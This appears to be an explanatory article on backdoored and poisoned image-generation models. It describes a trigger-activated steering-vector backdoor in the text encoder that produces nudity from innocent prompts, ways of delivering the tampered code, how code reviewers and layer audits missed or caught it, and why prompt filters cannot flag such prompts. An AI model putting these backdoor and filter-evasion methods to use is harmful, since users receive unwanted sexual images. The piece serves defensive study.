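Here φ(x) is the encoder's internal representation of the prompt x, and T(x) is a detector that outputs 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The steering vector s is a fixed list of numbers that captures the difference between the encoder's representations of text about nudity and of similar text without it. If the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, the added term is zero and the model works as usual. If it does, the encoder's output shifts towards nudity, and the rest of the model generates a matching image.

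This design should avoid the main weakness of the basic meme attack, spillover to other prompts, because the extra term is zero unless the trigger is present. A check of the FID on ordinary captions would therefore look normal. Later fine-tuning doesn't disable the detector, because fine-tuning adjusts weights and the detector has none.

Briglia's team tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, a newer image generator, with nudity and violence as targets. They used 10,481 captions from MSCOCO, or COCO for short, and three smaller sets of prompts. One of these, with 463 prompts, consists of cleaned-up versions of prompts from a collection designed to attack safety filters. To score the results, they asked InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each image contained nudity. The shares of "yes" answers were as follows:

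| Model | COCO, no trigger | COCO, trigger | Cleaned-up prompts, no trigger | Cleaned-up prompts, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% | 19.3% | 2.4% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 7.8% | 71.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.8% | 90.5% | 7.8% | 95.7% |

The COCO columns are the most relevant to innocent requests. Another 1,600 benign prompts gave almost the same rates, between 19.6% and 90.1% with the trigger. In the last set, which had only 44 prompts, 75% to 77% of pictures counted as nude with the trigger. Even without it, 14% to 23% did, so those prompts were hardly neutral.

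Briglia and colleagues suggest that newer models are more vulnerable because their text encoders are more expressive. Their comparison doesn't really support this for FLUX.1, because they steered it much harder than the two versions of Stable Diffusion. At the setting they used for those, FLUX.1 produced nudity for only 18.1% of the cleaned-up prompts, well below either version. The high figures show what an attacker can achieve after tuning the attack to each model, but they don't show which models are easier to attack.

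All the counts in the table depend on one automatic judge, InstructBLIP, and a picture counted as a success only if InstructBLIP detected nudity in it. For FLUX.1, the nudity detector NudeNet also found more nudity when the trigger was active, which makes a large error less likely. An image filter that used InstructBLIP with the same question would have blocked every picture counted as a success.

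People would almost never type the trigger used in these tests by accident, so an ordinary request for a cat would have returned a cat. In separate tests on models that answer questions about pictures, the team used everyday words as triggers, and the attack also worked. The mechanism would also allow everyday triggers in an image generator. A common word would reach more innocent users, but it would also be more likely to come up when the company tests the model.

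The altered code also has to reach the victim's machine. Many models on Hugging Face come with their own code, which the loading software runs only if the user gives permission. Briglia and colleagues argue that this is a weak barrier, because widely used models from Microsoft and Salesforce require the same permission. Mascellino also reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) that three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, let a malicious model run code despite this safeguard. An attacker could also offer the code as a software package, described as a faster version of a known model. A company can avoid this particular attack by loading only the weights into an official copy of the software, because that copy lacks the calculation that detects the trigger.

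### Could a reviewer spot it?

Briglia's team asked 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, to review four code files. Two belonged to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and two to BLIP, the model used for the similarity scores in the meme study. In each pair, one file was clean and the other had a backdoor that changed about 1% to 1.5% of the code. The participants first had 15 minutes to say which version they preferred, with no hint that anything was wrong. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored file for Qwen3-VL and ten chose it for BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern.

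The team then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several pointed to harmless code instead.

The test was easy in one respect, because the participants already had the right files and didn't have to search a whole repository. But five minutes is very little time to read an unfamiliar file, 14 people is a small group, and none of the files came from an image generator. The team treats the results as qualitative. A real company might have a better option than reading the code. If the model is presented as a version of a well-known one, software can compare its code with the official release and list every changed line. This doesn't work for a new design, which has no official version to compare it with.

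As an alternative to human review, Briglia and colleagues propose an audit that watches the model while it runs. A model processes its input in layers, and the representation normally changes in a regular way from one layer to the next. Adding a steering vector causes a sudden jump. The audit measures the change with the cosine similarity between each layer and the next:

$$\psi(x) = [\cos(\phi_0,\phi_1),\ \cos(\phi_1,\phi_2),\ \ldots,\ \cos(\phi_{L-1},\phi_L)]$$

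The defender records these values for a set of clean inputs and trains an anomaly detector on them, without needing any backdoored examples. When a new input produces an unusual pattern, the system raises an alert and tries to identify the word responsible.

On Qwen3-VL, the audit caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, it caught 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. It also identified the word containing the trigger in 99.8% of cases on Qwen3-VL and 94.0% on BLIP. The false alarms would be a serious burden. At the BLIP rate, a service with a million clean requests a day would get about 99,000 false alerts, though tracing each one to a single word would make them easier to sort.

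Briglia and colleagues didn't try the audit on Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, so its accuracy for sexual pictures is unknown. The audit also reacts only when a prompt contains the trigger, so a company that ran it before launch would find nothing unless a test prompt happened to include it. In a live service, the audit could stop the request before the picture reached anyone. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the audit could make each jump smaller by spreading the change over several layers.

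### Unsafe pictures from untampered models

Ordinary image models sometimes return sexual pictures to people who didn't ask for them. *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (Qu, 2023) summarises tests of four models, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. Harmless captions of everyday photographs produced unsafe pictures 0.5% of the time, compared with between 15.83% and 50.56% for prompts chosen to be harmful.

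The 0.5% covers violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as well as sexual ones, so the sexual share is lower unless every unsafe picture was sexual. Wu and colleagues put the accuracy of Qu's classifier at over 90%, so some or even all of the 0.5% could be false alarms.

The newer figures are similar. In the study of code backdoors, the models produced apparent nudity for 0.3% to 0.8% of COCO captions without the trigger, or roughly 30 to 85 pictures per model. Friedrich and colleagues reported rates of 0.5% to 1.2% for safe prompts, but they counted several kinds of unsafe content. Because the studies used different judges and definitions, it is impossible to say whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2023.

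The rate can be far higher for pictures of people. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a smaller model, F-Lite, plain descriptions such as "a man with grey hair" and asked for a full-length, realistic photo, without trying to get around any safeguard. Sixty women and non-binary people then rated 1,200 of the pictures on a six-point scale from safe to sexualised or nude, with three people rating each picture. About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale. Descriptions of supposedly unattractive features, such as a hooked nose, led to higher ratings. F-Lite's developers had trained it only on images labelled safe for work, yet the ratings for the two models did not differ significantly.

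The paper's summary overstates the result when it describes 22% of the pictures as having "contained explicit content". The question for raters covered anything sexualised, so a suggestive pose or tight clothing could get a high score, and the raters agreed only moderately. Some of the pictures did contain nudity that nobody had asked for. But most of the gap between 22% and less than 1% probably comes from the broader definition and the subject matter, as COCO captions often describe food, animals or traffic.

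Chance also plays a part, because every picture starts from fresh random noise. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that the same prompt can produce a safe picture from one random starting point and an unsafe picture from another.

One sexual image is therefore poor proof of tampering. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, that the backdoor returns a sexual image 90% of the time, and that an ordinary model does so 0.5% of the time. The first two figures are invented. A single sexual image multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.9 / 0.005 = 180, but this raises the probability from 0.01% to only about 1.8%. Even that is too high, because it assumes that the user typed the attacker's chosen prompt.

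If the same prompt gives a second sexual picture, the probability rises to about 76%. This holds only if an ordinary model's faults are independent, and they often aren't, because some prompts produce them much more often than others. Two sexualised pictures in a row would be hard to explain as bad luck if the prompt was "a photo of a cat", but may mean very little if it was "a full-length photo of a woman".

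The ordinary error rate also gives an attacker some cover, because a company that receives one complaint will probably blame a random fault.

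## Why do lists of forbidden concepts miss a poisoned prompt?

Pictures from a poisoned model in a live service still have to get past the company's filters. Many of these filters compare each prompt or picture with a concept list, a fixed set of forbidden words or embeddings. Against a poisoned model, the list is much more useful for checking pictures than prompts, because a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" contains nothing to match.

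### Lists of words

The simplest filter is a word blacklist. It blocks a prompt p if any string w on the list L appears in it:

$$\text{block } p \iff \text{some } w \in L \text{ is a substring of } p$$

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) names Midjourney as a service that refuses prompts containing certain words. This method is fast and takes little computation, but it is literal. A list that contains "sex" would block a request for a picture of the Essex coast, and it would miss any sexual prompt whose wording isn't on the list.

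Liu's team tested a blacklist on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. It classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly when the harmful ones used words from the list, but only 54.9% when synonyms replaced those words. A filter that let everything through would be right 50% of the time.

Keyword lists work very well against people who openly ask for sexual images. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate two pictures from each of a set of plainly pornographic prompts. Without a filter, 97.6% of the prompts produced at least one explicit picture. A keyword list cut this to 2.1%, while a filter that judged the finished pictures cut it only to 17.2%. The comparison favours the keyword list, because the team compiled it for its own collection of prompts and had rewritten those prompts to make their meaning clear. Still, the conclusion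 that risky prompts are generally easier to spot than risky pictures is plausible for users who say what they want.

A poisoned model reverses that order, because the nudity is in the picture and not in the request.

### Lists of meanings

Latent Guard was designed to fix the problem with synonyms. It adds a small trainable layer on top of the image model's own text encoder and checks whether the prompt is close in meaning to any concept on the list.

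The layer uses cross-attention, the mechanism that also lets a prompt steer the denoiser. Here the forbidden concept supplies the query, and the words of the prompt supply the keys and values. If the concept is "murder" and the prompt is "a man gets murdered", the layer should give most of the weight to "murdered" and little to the other words. The result is an embedding of the prompt as it relates to that one concept. The filter repeats this for every concept on the list and blocks the prompt if any of the matches is close enough:

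$$\text{block } p \iff \min_{c \in C} D_{\cos}(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma$$

Here C is the concept list, h_c is the embedding of concept c, and h_{p,c} is the embedding of the prompt in relation to c. D_cos is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), so a small distance means a close match. The operator sets the threshold γ.

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts around each concept and a harmless version of each prompt, such as "a man gets kissed". Training pulled each concept towards its harmful prompts and pushed it away from the harmless ones. The full data set has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts, but the filter never checked a prompt against all 723 concepts at once. The team used 578 concepts for training and kept 145 back to test the filter on concepts it had not been trained on.

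Latent Guard classified 86.8% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones named a listed concept and 82.8% when they used synonyms. The results for the 145 new concepts were almost the same. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about a millisecond, and an operator can add a concept without retraining. However, the filter depends heavily on what is on the list. On a separate collection of prompts, cutting the list to a tenth of its size lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 54.8%, which is not much better than guessing.

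These improvements help filters catch sexual requests that are worded indirectly. They don't help with the cat prompt, because its literal meaning is innocent. A filter that interprets meaning more accurately should be even more likely to classify it as harmless.

### Newer prompt safeguards

Recent designs rely less on fixed lists, but most still begin by judging the prompt. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the embedding of the marker that the text encoder places at the end of every prompt sums up the whole prompt, and that harmless and hostile prompts form separate clusters. In their system, *SafeGuider*, a small neural network uses this embedding to score the prompt's safety between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the image generator. For any other prompt, the system searches for words to remove until what remains is safe, then generates an image from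 that.

Qi's team built the network from 19,860 prompts, keeping about a fifth for testing. Just under half of the prompts were ordinary captions, and the rest were hostile prompts that used euphemisms or strings of odd symbols to obtain unsafe pictures. SafeGuider missed at most 5.48% of the hostile prompts in any test set on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and at most 6.44% on FLUX.1. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of one set of ordinary captions and 0.15% of another.

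*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable outside test, in which 11.44% of the pictures generated from sexual prompts were still unsafe with SafeGuider in place. Jing's team counted unsafe pictures, whereas Qi's team counted prompts that got past the filter, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Jing and colleagues' own method adds a learned "defensive" embedding to the prompt, which steers the picture away from unsafe content. A second network estimates how toxic the prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this score γ sets the strength of the defence:

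$$v' = \gamma\, v^{*}$$

where v* is the defensive embedding at full strength and v′ is what the system actually adds. For a harmless prompt, γ is close to 0 and the defence is practically off. Earlier methods of this type applied the same strength to every prompt, which made harmless pictures worse. Turning the defence down is a sensible choice for ordinary users, but it also removes any protection that a constant defence might have given against a poisoned cat prompt.

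*Disciplined Diffusion* has a similar limitation, even though it also examines the picture. Zhang and colleagues compare the prompt with whole groups of harmful and harmless concepts instead of single concepts. If the prompt looks harmful, the system finds the part of the picture that best matches the harmful concepts and edits only that part. It takes those concepts from the prompt, so a request for a cat should give it no harmful concepts to look for in the picture.

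Researchers designed all these safeguards for hostile users and tested them on hostile prompts, adding ordinary captions to measure false alarms. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) divides earlier research into work on openly explicit prompts and work on disguised ones, but an innocent prompt that triggers a poisoned model is neither. SafeGuider's 5.48% miss rate covers only hostile prompts, so it can't be used to estimate how often SafeGuider would catch a prompt of this kind.

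### The same prompt gets the same verdict

There is a more basic reason why a better prompt filter wouldn't help. Suppose that two companies use the same filter, which reads only the text of the request. One runs a clean model and the other runs a poisoned copy. A customer of each company types "a photo of a cat". Both filters receive the same string of letters, so they must give the same verdict. If θ stands for the weights of the clean model and θ′ for those of the poisoned one, then for any prompt p:

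$$P(\text{block} \mid p, \theta') = P(\text{block} \mid p, \theta)$$

The left side is the filter's chance of blocking the poisoned prompt. The right side is its chance of wrongly blocking the same prompt when the model isn't poisoned. A company can raise the chance of catching the poisoned prompt only by raising the chance of a wrong refusal by the same amount. In practice, the filter blocks either every request for a photo of a cat or none of them, and no company that sells pictures would block them all.

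This argument follows from what the filter receives as input, not from an experiment, and it applies equally to a word list, a list of meanings and a large language model that analyzes the request carefully. It also means that lowering the false alarm rate, the usual measure of a filter's quality, makes the filter more certain to let an ordinary poisoned prompt through.

SafeGuider flagged 0.15% of a set of everyday captions. If an attacker picked one of those captions at random as the trigger, SafeGuider would have a 0.15% chance of flagging it, and the attacker could lower that chance by choosing deliberately. Prompt filters that perform very differently against hostile users are equally ineffective here. In tests by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service missed 91.00% of one set of sexual prompts and SafeGuider missed 5.48%, but the cat prompt contains nothing that either filter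 is meant to flag.

The argument is strongest when the trigger is an everyday phrase. A prompt filter could in principle refuse an odd token along with other strange text, and few customers would mind, but even that may be difficult. *BlackMirror* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors in image models, notes that attackers can place triggers in natural-sounding prompts without disturbing the wording, which makes an attack hard to recognise from the text alone.

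The argument also depends on nobody knowing which prompt is poisoned. After the first complaints, a company could add "cat" to its list and refuse all requests for cats until it had replaced the model. A word list would work poorly here, because Wu and colleagues found that the backdoor responds to the idea of a cat more than to an exact phrase. A filter such as Latent Guard would cover more of the ways people ask for a cat, but it would refuse all of those requests.

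### Filters that read more than the prompt

The equation above holds only if the filter's input is independent of the model's weights. Latent Guard and SafeGuider don't fully meet this condition, because both can use embeddings from the image model's own text encoder. If an attacker altered that encoder, the filter might receive a different input for the same prompt. Any conclusion about how such filters handle poisoned models is inference, because their published tests varied the prompts but did not use poisoned models.

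Whether the filter can detect the change depends mostly on which part of the model the attacker altered. If it was only the denoiser, the encoder still produces exactly the same numbers for "a photo of a cat", and the filter can't detect anything. This case is realistic, because training can leave the encoder unchanged, as it did with *Lens*. Wu and colleagues don't say whether their fine-tuning altered the encoder, so it is unclear whether this kind of filter could have worked in the experiment with the cat prompt.

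If the attacker altered the text encoder, a filter that reads the encoder's shifted output could flag the prompt as close to a forbidden concept, even though its words are innocent. The clearest example is Briglia and colleagues' code backdoor, which works inside the text encoder.

But the filter would have to read the altered output, and it may not. Qi's team lists as an advantage that SafeGuider can also work with a separate copy of CLIP, which makes it easy to attach to new image models. A clean separate copy would produce an ordinary embedding for the cat prompt, so the company would again be checking only the text. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 each use two kinds of text encoder, CLIP and a language model called T5. A filter that reads one of them could miss a change in the other.

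Liu's team trained Latent Guard on top of a particular text encoder, which could cause a further problem if a company trained its own filter on the encoder of a tampered model it had downloaded. The training data would probably include ordinary captions about cats, labelled as safe, so the filter could learn to treat the shifted embedding of a cat prompt as harmless. This is less likely with a trigger that people almost never type, because the training data wouldn't contain it.

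Some newer safeguards avoid these difficulties by looking at what the generator does with the prompt. *InGuard* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, starts with a classifier that grades each prompt by its embedding. It refuses the worst prompts, adjusts the embeddings of doubtful ones and passes harmless ones unchanged. So far, this is no help with a poisoned cat prompt. But InGuard then checks every request that reaches the generator, whatever grade it received, by estimating partway through what the finished picture will contain:

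$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1 - t)\,v$$

In this formula, t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, x_t is the compressed picture at the current step, and v is the direction from noise to picture that the denoiser predicts. Following that direction for the remaining distance gives a rough estimate of the finished picture. In one example, the estimate showed a recognisable scene after three or four of about nine steps, while the compressed picture was still visibly noisy. A classifier checks this estimate and stops generation if it detects unsafe content.

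A poisoned prompt about a cat would pass the first check, but the second would still judge the picture as it forms. *InGuard* reports an overall safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on five image models. That figure combines all the safeguards and comes from a benchmark whose risky prompts describe risky pictures, so it doesn't measure how often the second check would catch nudity produced from an innocent prompt.

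*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes an even earlier check. The system records how the generator responds to a prompt in the first denoising steps and passes a compact summary to a simple linear classifier. It doesn't need to decode a picture or use a separate encoder. A poisoned denoiser must at some point respond to "cat" differently from a clean one, so the argument about prompt filters doesn't apply here. But the classifier might not recognise the difference, because it was trained on responses to prompts that ask for unsafe pictures, and a poisoned model may respond differently while producing a similar picture.

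### A list applied to the picture

The original Stable Diffusion safety checker also uses a concept list, but applies it to the finished picture. Its developers published the code without explaining it, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the rule from the code.

After the generator finishes, CLIP turns the picture into an embedding. The checker compares this with 17 stored embeddings, each made from a word or short phrase for a forbidden concept. Because CLIP learned to place pictures near captions that describe them, a picture of a naked person should lie fairly close to the word "nude". The checker blocks the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, which is between 0.18 and 0.22.

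The checker also stores three concepts related to children. A match with one of these doesn't block a picture by itself. It lowers the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts, so the checker becomes stricter. The full rule is:

$$\text{block } x \iff \cos(E(x), c_i) > t_i - a \ \text{ for some } i \in \{1, \dots, 17\}$$

Here E(x) is the embedding of the picture, c_i is a sexual concept and t_i is its threshold. The adjustment a is a small positive number if the picture is close to any of the three child-related concepts, and zero otherwise.

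The developers released the embeddings of the concepts but not the words, and told Rando's team that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The team still recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and came close on the other two, by running a long list of candidate words through CLIP and looking for identical embeddings. All 17 concern nudity or sex rather than violence. Rando and colleagues object that the secrecy kept app developers from learning what the checker covers. Their complaint is fair, because a company could easily assume that something called a safety checker would also stop pictures of people being killed.

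Matching by similarity can also block harmless pictures. The team asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15, although none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places Trump close to the concept "nsfw" for reasons unrelated to nudity. Such mistakes seem rare for everyday subjects. In tests by Qi's team, the checker let through 99.43% of pictures generated from ordinary captions. Rando and colleagues also found that this matching becomes weaker when a picture contains many different things.

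### The cat prompt in all three filters

The example below shows how the filters differ. The scores and Latent Guard's threshold of 0.50 are invented, but 0.19 is the checker's real threshold for the concept "nude". In every case, the user types "a photo of a cat". Both tampered models return a picture of a naked woman.

| Filter | Blocks when | Clean model | Altered denoiser | Altered text encoder |
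|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | the prompt contains at least 1 listed word | 0: allowed | 0: allowed | 0: allowed |
| Latent Guard | the smallest distance to a concept is below 0.50 | 0.82: allowed | 0.82: allowed | 0.45: blocked |
| Stable Diffusion checker | the picture's similarity to "nude" is above 0.19 | 0.11: allowed | 0.24: blocked | 0.24: blocked |

The word blacklist finds nothing in any of the three cases because the prompt is the same in each. Latent Guard gives 0.82 for both the clean model and the one with the altered denoiser because their encoder is the same. The 0.45 for the altered encoder is the most speculative number in the table. A smaller shift in the embedding might give 0.60, and the prompt would pass. Of the three filters, only the checker responds to both kinds of tampering, because it compares the list with the picture, which changes in both cases.

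The result would be different if the attacker's target were a hateful meme. Suppose that the cat prompt returned Pepe the Frog, and that the picture's highest similarity to any of the 17 concepts, measured against its threshold, was 0.12. The checker would allow it, as Wu and colleagues report the real checker does with the original meme. If the change were in the denoiser, the two prompt filters would give the same scores as before, because they check only the prompt.

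Wu and colleagues recommend that companies compare generated pictures with a list of known hateful memes and add new ones promptly. This would help, but somebody has to recognise each meme first, and memes keep changing. A list of sexual concepts needs much less upkeep because the visible features of nudity stay the same, so this type of filter can probably catch sexual pictures more easily than hateful memes.

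How much easier is unclear, because Wu and colleagues did not report running the checker on the sexual pictures from their experiment. The score of 0.24 in the table applies only if the poisoned model draws unmistakable nudity. Weak poisoning with the frog meme left some cats only partly changed. If weak poisoning with nudity produced a mixture of cat and human body, the picture might score below 0.19 and still upset the person who received it.

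## How well do image classifiers recognise sexual content?

Image classifiers recognise sexual pictures much better than hateful memes, but they can still miss most sexual pictures. In a 2026 comparison of three classifiers on generated pictures, one missed about 30% of the sexual ones, another missed about 70%, and the third did no better than guessing. These misses matter most with a poisoned model, because the prompt filter offers no protection against it.

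### Sexual images compared with memes

Wu and colleagues support their claim that memes are harder to classify by reporting that Qu's classifier is over 90% accurate on unsafe images but only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. The first figure covers all five kinds of unsafe image that Qu tested for, not just sexual content, so it could hide a weak result in any one of them. One of the five is hateful content, which makes the contrast with hateful memes less clear.

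Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) report results for each category of harm in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They had a language model rewrite news captions as harmful prompts, and gave both versions to five image models with the external safety filters switched off. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures for sexual content, violence, self-harm, stereotypes and hate speech, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and extreme. Each picture received at least four ratings, and the team counted anything from mild upwards as unsafe.

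They used these ratings to test OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a random unsafe picture a higher score than a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Content | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
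| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Hate speech | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI and Rekognition classifiers rank sexual images well but perform close to chance on hate speech and stereotypes. ShieldGemma, by contrast, does better on hate speech than on sexual content.

Part of the gap exists because the OpenAI and ShieldGemma classifiers have no category for hate speech or stereotypes in pictures. The team used the highest score in any category instead. A classifier trained on hateful images might do much better.

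The human ratings are better evidence that sexual content is inherently easier to recognise. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.85 for sexual content, 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for stereotypes. But all eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and people from more varied backgrounds might agree less about what counts as sexual.

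Wu and colleagues are probably right that sexual images are not the hard case, but they aren't the easiest either. The raters agreed just as well about violence, and OpenAI's classifier caught 68.6% of violent pictures but only 30.4% of sexual ones.

### The choice of threshold

A classifier can rank pictures well and still miss most of the sexual ones if the service sets the threshold for flagging them too high. OpenAI's public moderation model returns both a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A company can accept OpenAI's threshold by using the flag, or set its own by using the score.

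Giakoumoglou's team used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. They published the results as recall, the share of sexual pictures that a classifier catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Those percentages correspond to roughly these counts, with about 184 sexual pictures among the 1,500:

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Sexual pictures caught | Sexual pictures missed | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
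|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30.4% | 98.2% | 56 | 128 | 1 |
| Rekognition | 70.7% | 64.7% | 130 | 54 | 71 |
| ShieldGemma | 20.1% | 10.0% | 37 | 147 | 333 |

OpenAI's classifier was almost never wrong when it flagged a picture, but it missed more than two thirds of the sexual ones. Its AUC was 0.92, so it must have given many of the missed pictures higher scores than most harmless ones. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more of them, but also raised more false alarms. Rekognition's results roughly illustrate this trade-off, although it is a different classifier.

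ShieldGemma flagged about 20% of the sexual pictures and 25% of the others, so moving its threshold would mostly exchange missed sexual pictures for false alarms, or the reverse. It ranked violent pictures reasonably well, which suggests that the weakness is specific to sexual content rather than a result of running the model incorrectly.

The study counted even mildly sexual pictures as unsafe, which explains some of the misses by OpenAI's classifier, but not most of them. Just under a third of the sexual pictures were mild, and raters called the remaining 127 or so moderate or extreme. Even if all 56 pictures the classifier caught were moderate or extreme, it still missed more than half of that group. It may have caught all the extreme pictures, since there were only 17.

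### Photographs and generated pictures

Every picture in this test came from an image generator. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that this made the task harder, because companies probably train their classifiers mainly on real photographs. This is plausible, but they didn't test the classifiers on real sexual photographs for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much accuracy the classifiers lose on generated pictures.

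Another experiment in the same study shows that training data can matter this much. It tested programs designed to detect AI-generated pictures. One of them, SPAI, gave harmless generated pictures an average score of 87.6% and extreme ones 79.9%. After further training on pictures from social media, some of them explicit, it averaged 81.4% for harmless pictures and 97.3% for extreme ones. Most of the extreme pictures were gory, not sexual, and recognising a generated picture is a different task from recognising nudity. Still, a detector trained only on everyday scenes seems to do worse on other kinds of pictures.

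The results for individual image models complicate the explanation. The next table compares how often people and OpenAI's classifier found sexual content in pictures made from sexual prompts. People rated 50 pictures per model, while the classifier rated the full set, so small differences mean little.

| Image model | People found sexual content | OpenAI's classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 54.0% | 45.8% |
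| Juggernaut-XL | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 66.0% | 10.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32.0% | 10.6% |

An artificial look does not seem to be the classifier's main problem. The number of pictures it flagged came closest to the human count on AbsoluteReality, even though the raters considered about three quarters of that model's pictures unrealistic. The classifier did worst on FLUX.1, which produced the most realistic harmful pictures of the five models.

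How explicit the pictures were may explain this better. Hobbyists fine-tuned AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL from Stable Diffusion and advertise both as able to draw sexual content. These models' pictures may have been more graphic, while FLUX.1's may have been suggestive enough for a person to notice but not for the classifier to flag. This is a guess, because the study doesn't break down the severity ratings by image model.

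It would be mildly good news for anyone trying to detect a poisoned model, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model on pictures of naked women is doing much the same as those hobbyists. The results may therefore resemble AbsoluteReality's more than FLUX.1's. This wouldn't apply to weak poisoning that produces images that mix a cat and a person.

### The check in a commercial service

OpenAI's own image service uses a more elaborate check than its public API does. A model trained to reason about the company's policies examines the request and any uploaded pictures, then the finished picture before the user sees it. The results for the newer version of the service don't separate this check from the prompt filter, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does.

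OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke its rules. It then measured how many of the forbidden pictures each layer would have caught. The service has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before generating a picture.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
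|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |

Only the image layer's figures matter for a poisoned cat prompt, so on these numbers the share of forbidden pictures that get through would rise from 3.9% to 12.7% in standard mode, and from 12.5% to 23.1% in thinking mode. The catch rate may be lower in thinking mode because that mode turns most hostile requests into harmless pictures, and the ones that still break the rules could be subtler.

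A plain photographic nude might be easier to catch than these figures suggest, because they also cover violence and other categories. But the grader is itself an AI model, so a mistake it shares with the image check would not be counted as a miss. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, so a company can't tell from the card how many harmless pictures it would have to block to get the same result.

### Nudity, art, medicine and pornography

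Some errors come from the categories rather than the classifiers. A naked body can appear in an oil painting, a diagram for medical students, a leaflet about breast cancer or a pornographic photograph. The visible anatomy may be almost the same in all four, while the setting and purpose differ. A picture can also be plainly sexual when everyone in it is dressed. A classifier for nudity and a classifier for pornography should therefore disagree about some pictures even if both work perfectly.

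Giakoumoglou's raters had to consider both how graphic a picture was and what it seemed intended to depict or promote. These criteria are sensible for a person but hard to turn into a score. Some of the sexual pictures that all three classifiers missed were suggestive but not fully explicit, and some resembled real people.

Classifiers also make more errors on some groups of people than on others. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three widely used classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. Error rates also varied with skin tone. Dinkar's team found that ordinary image models sexualise people whom the prompt describes in neutral terms. The classifiers' bias makes this harder to measure, because an automatic count of sexualised pictures of women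 would include false alarms.

The boundary between pornography and artistic or medical nudity matters less for the poisoned cat prompt, because a request for a photo of a cat gives no reason to show a naked person at all. A check that reads the prompt and the picture together could apply a strict threshold when the prompt doesn't mention people, and a looser one when someone asks for a Renaissance painting of Venus. The looser threshold would tempt hostile users to describe pornography as art, so the service would still need a firm upper limit for every prompt.

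### When sexual images are rare

If few of the pictures a service generates are sexual, even an accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. Suppose a service generates 10 million pictures, of which 1 in 10,000, or 1,000, are sexual. A classifier that catches 95% of the sexual pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the non-sexual ones would flag 950 pictures correctly and about 100,000 wrongly.

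It will catch 950 sexual pictures and miss 50. It will also flag 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless pictures, which is 99,990. Of 100,940 flags in total, fewer than 1 in 100 is correct. In general, if π is the share of pictures that are sexual, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

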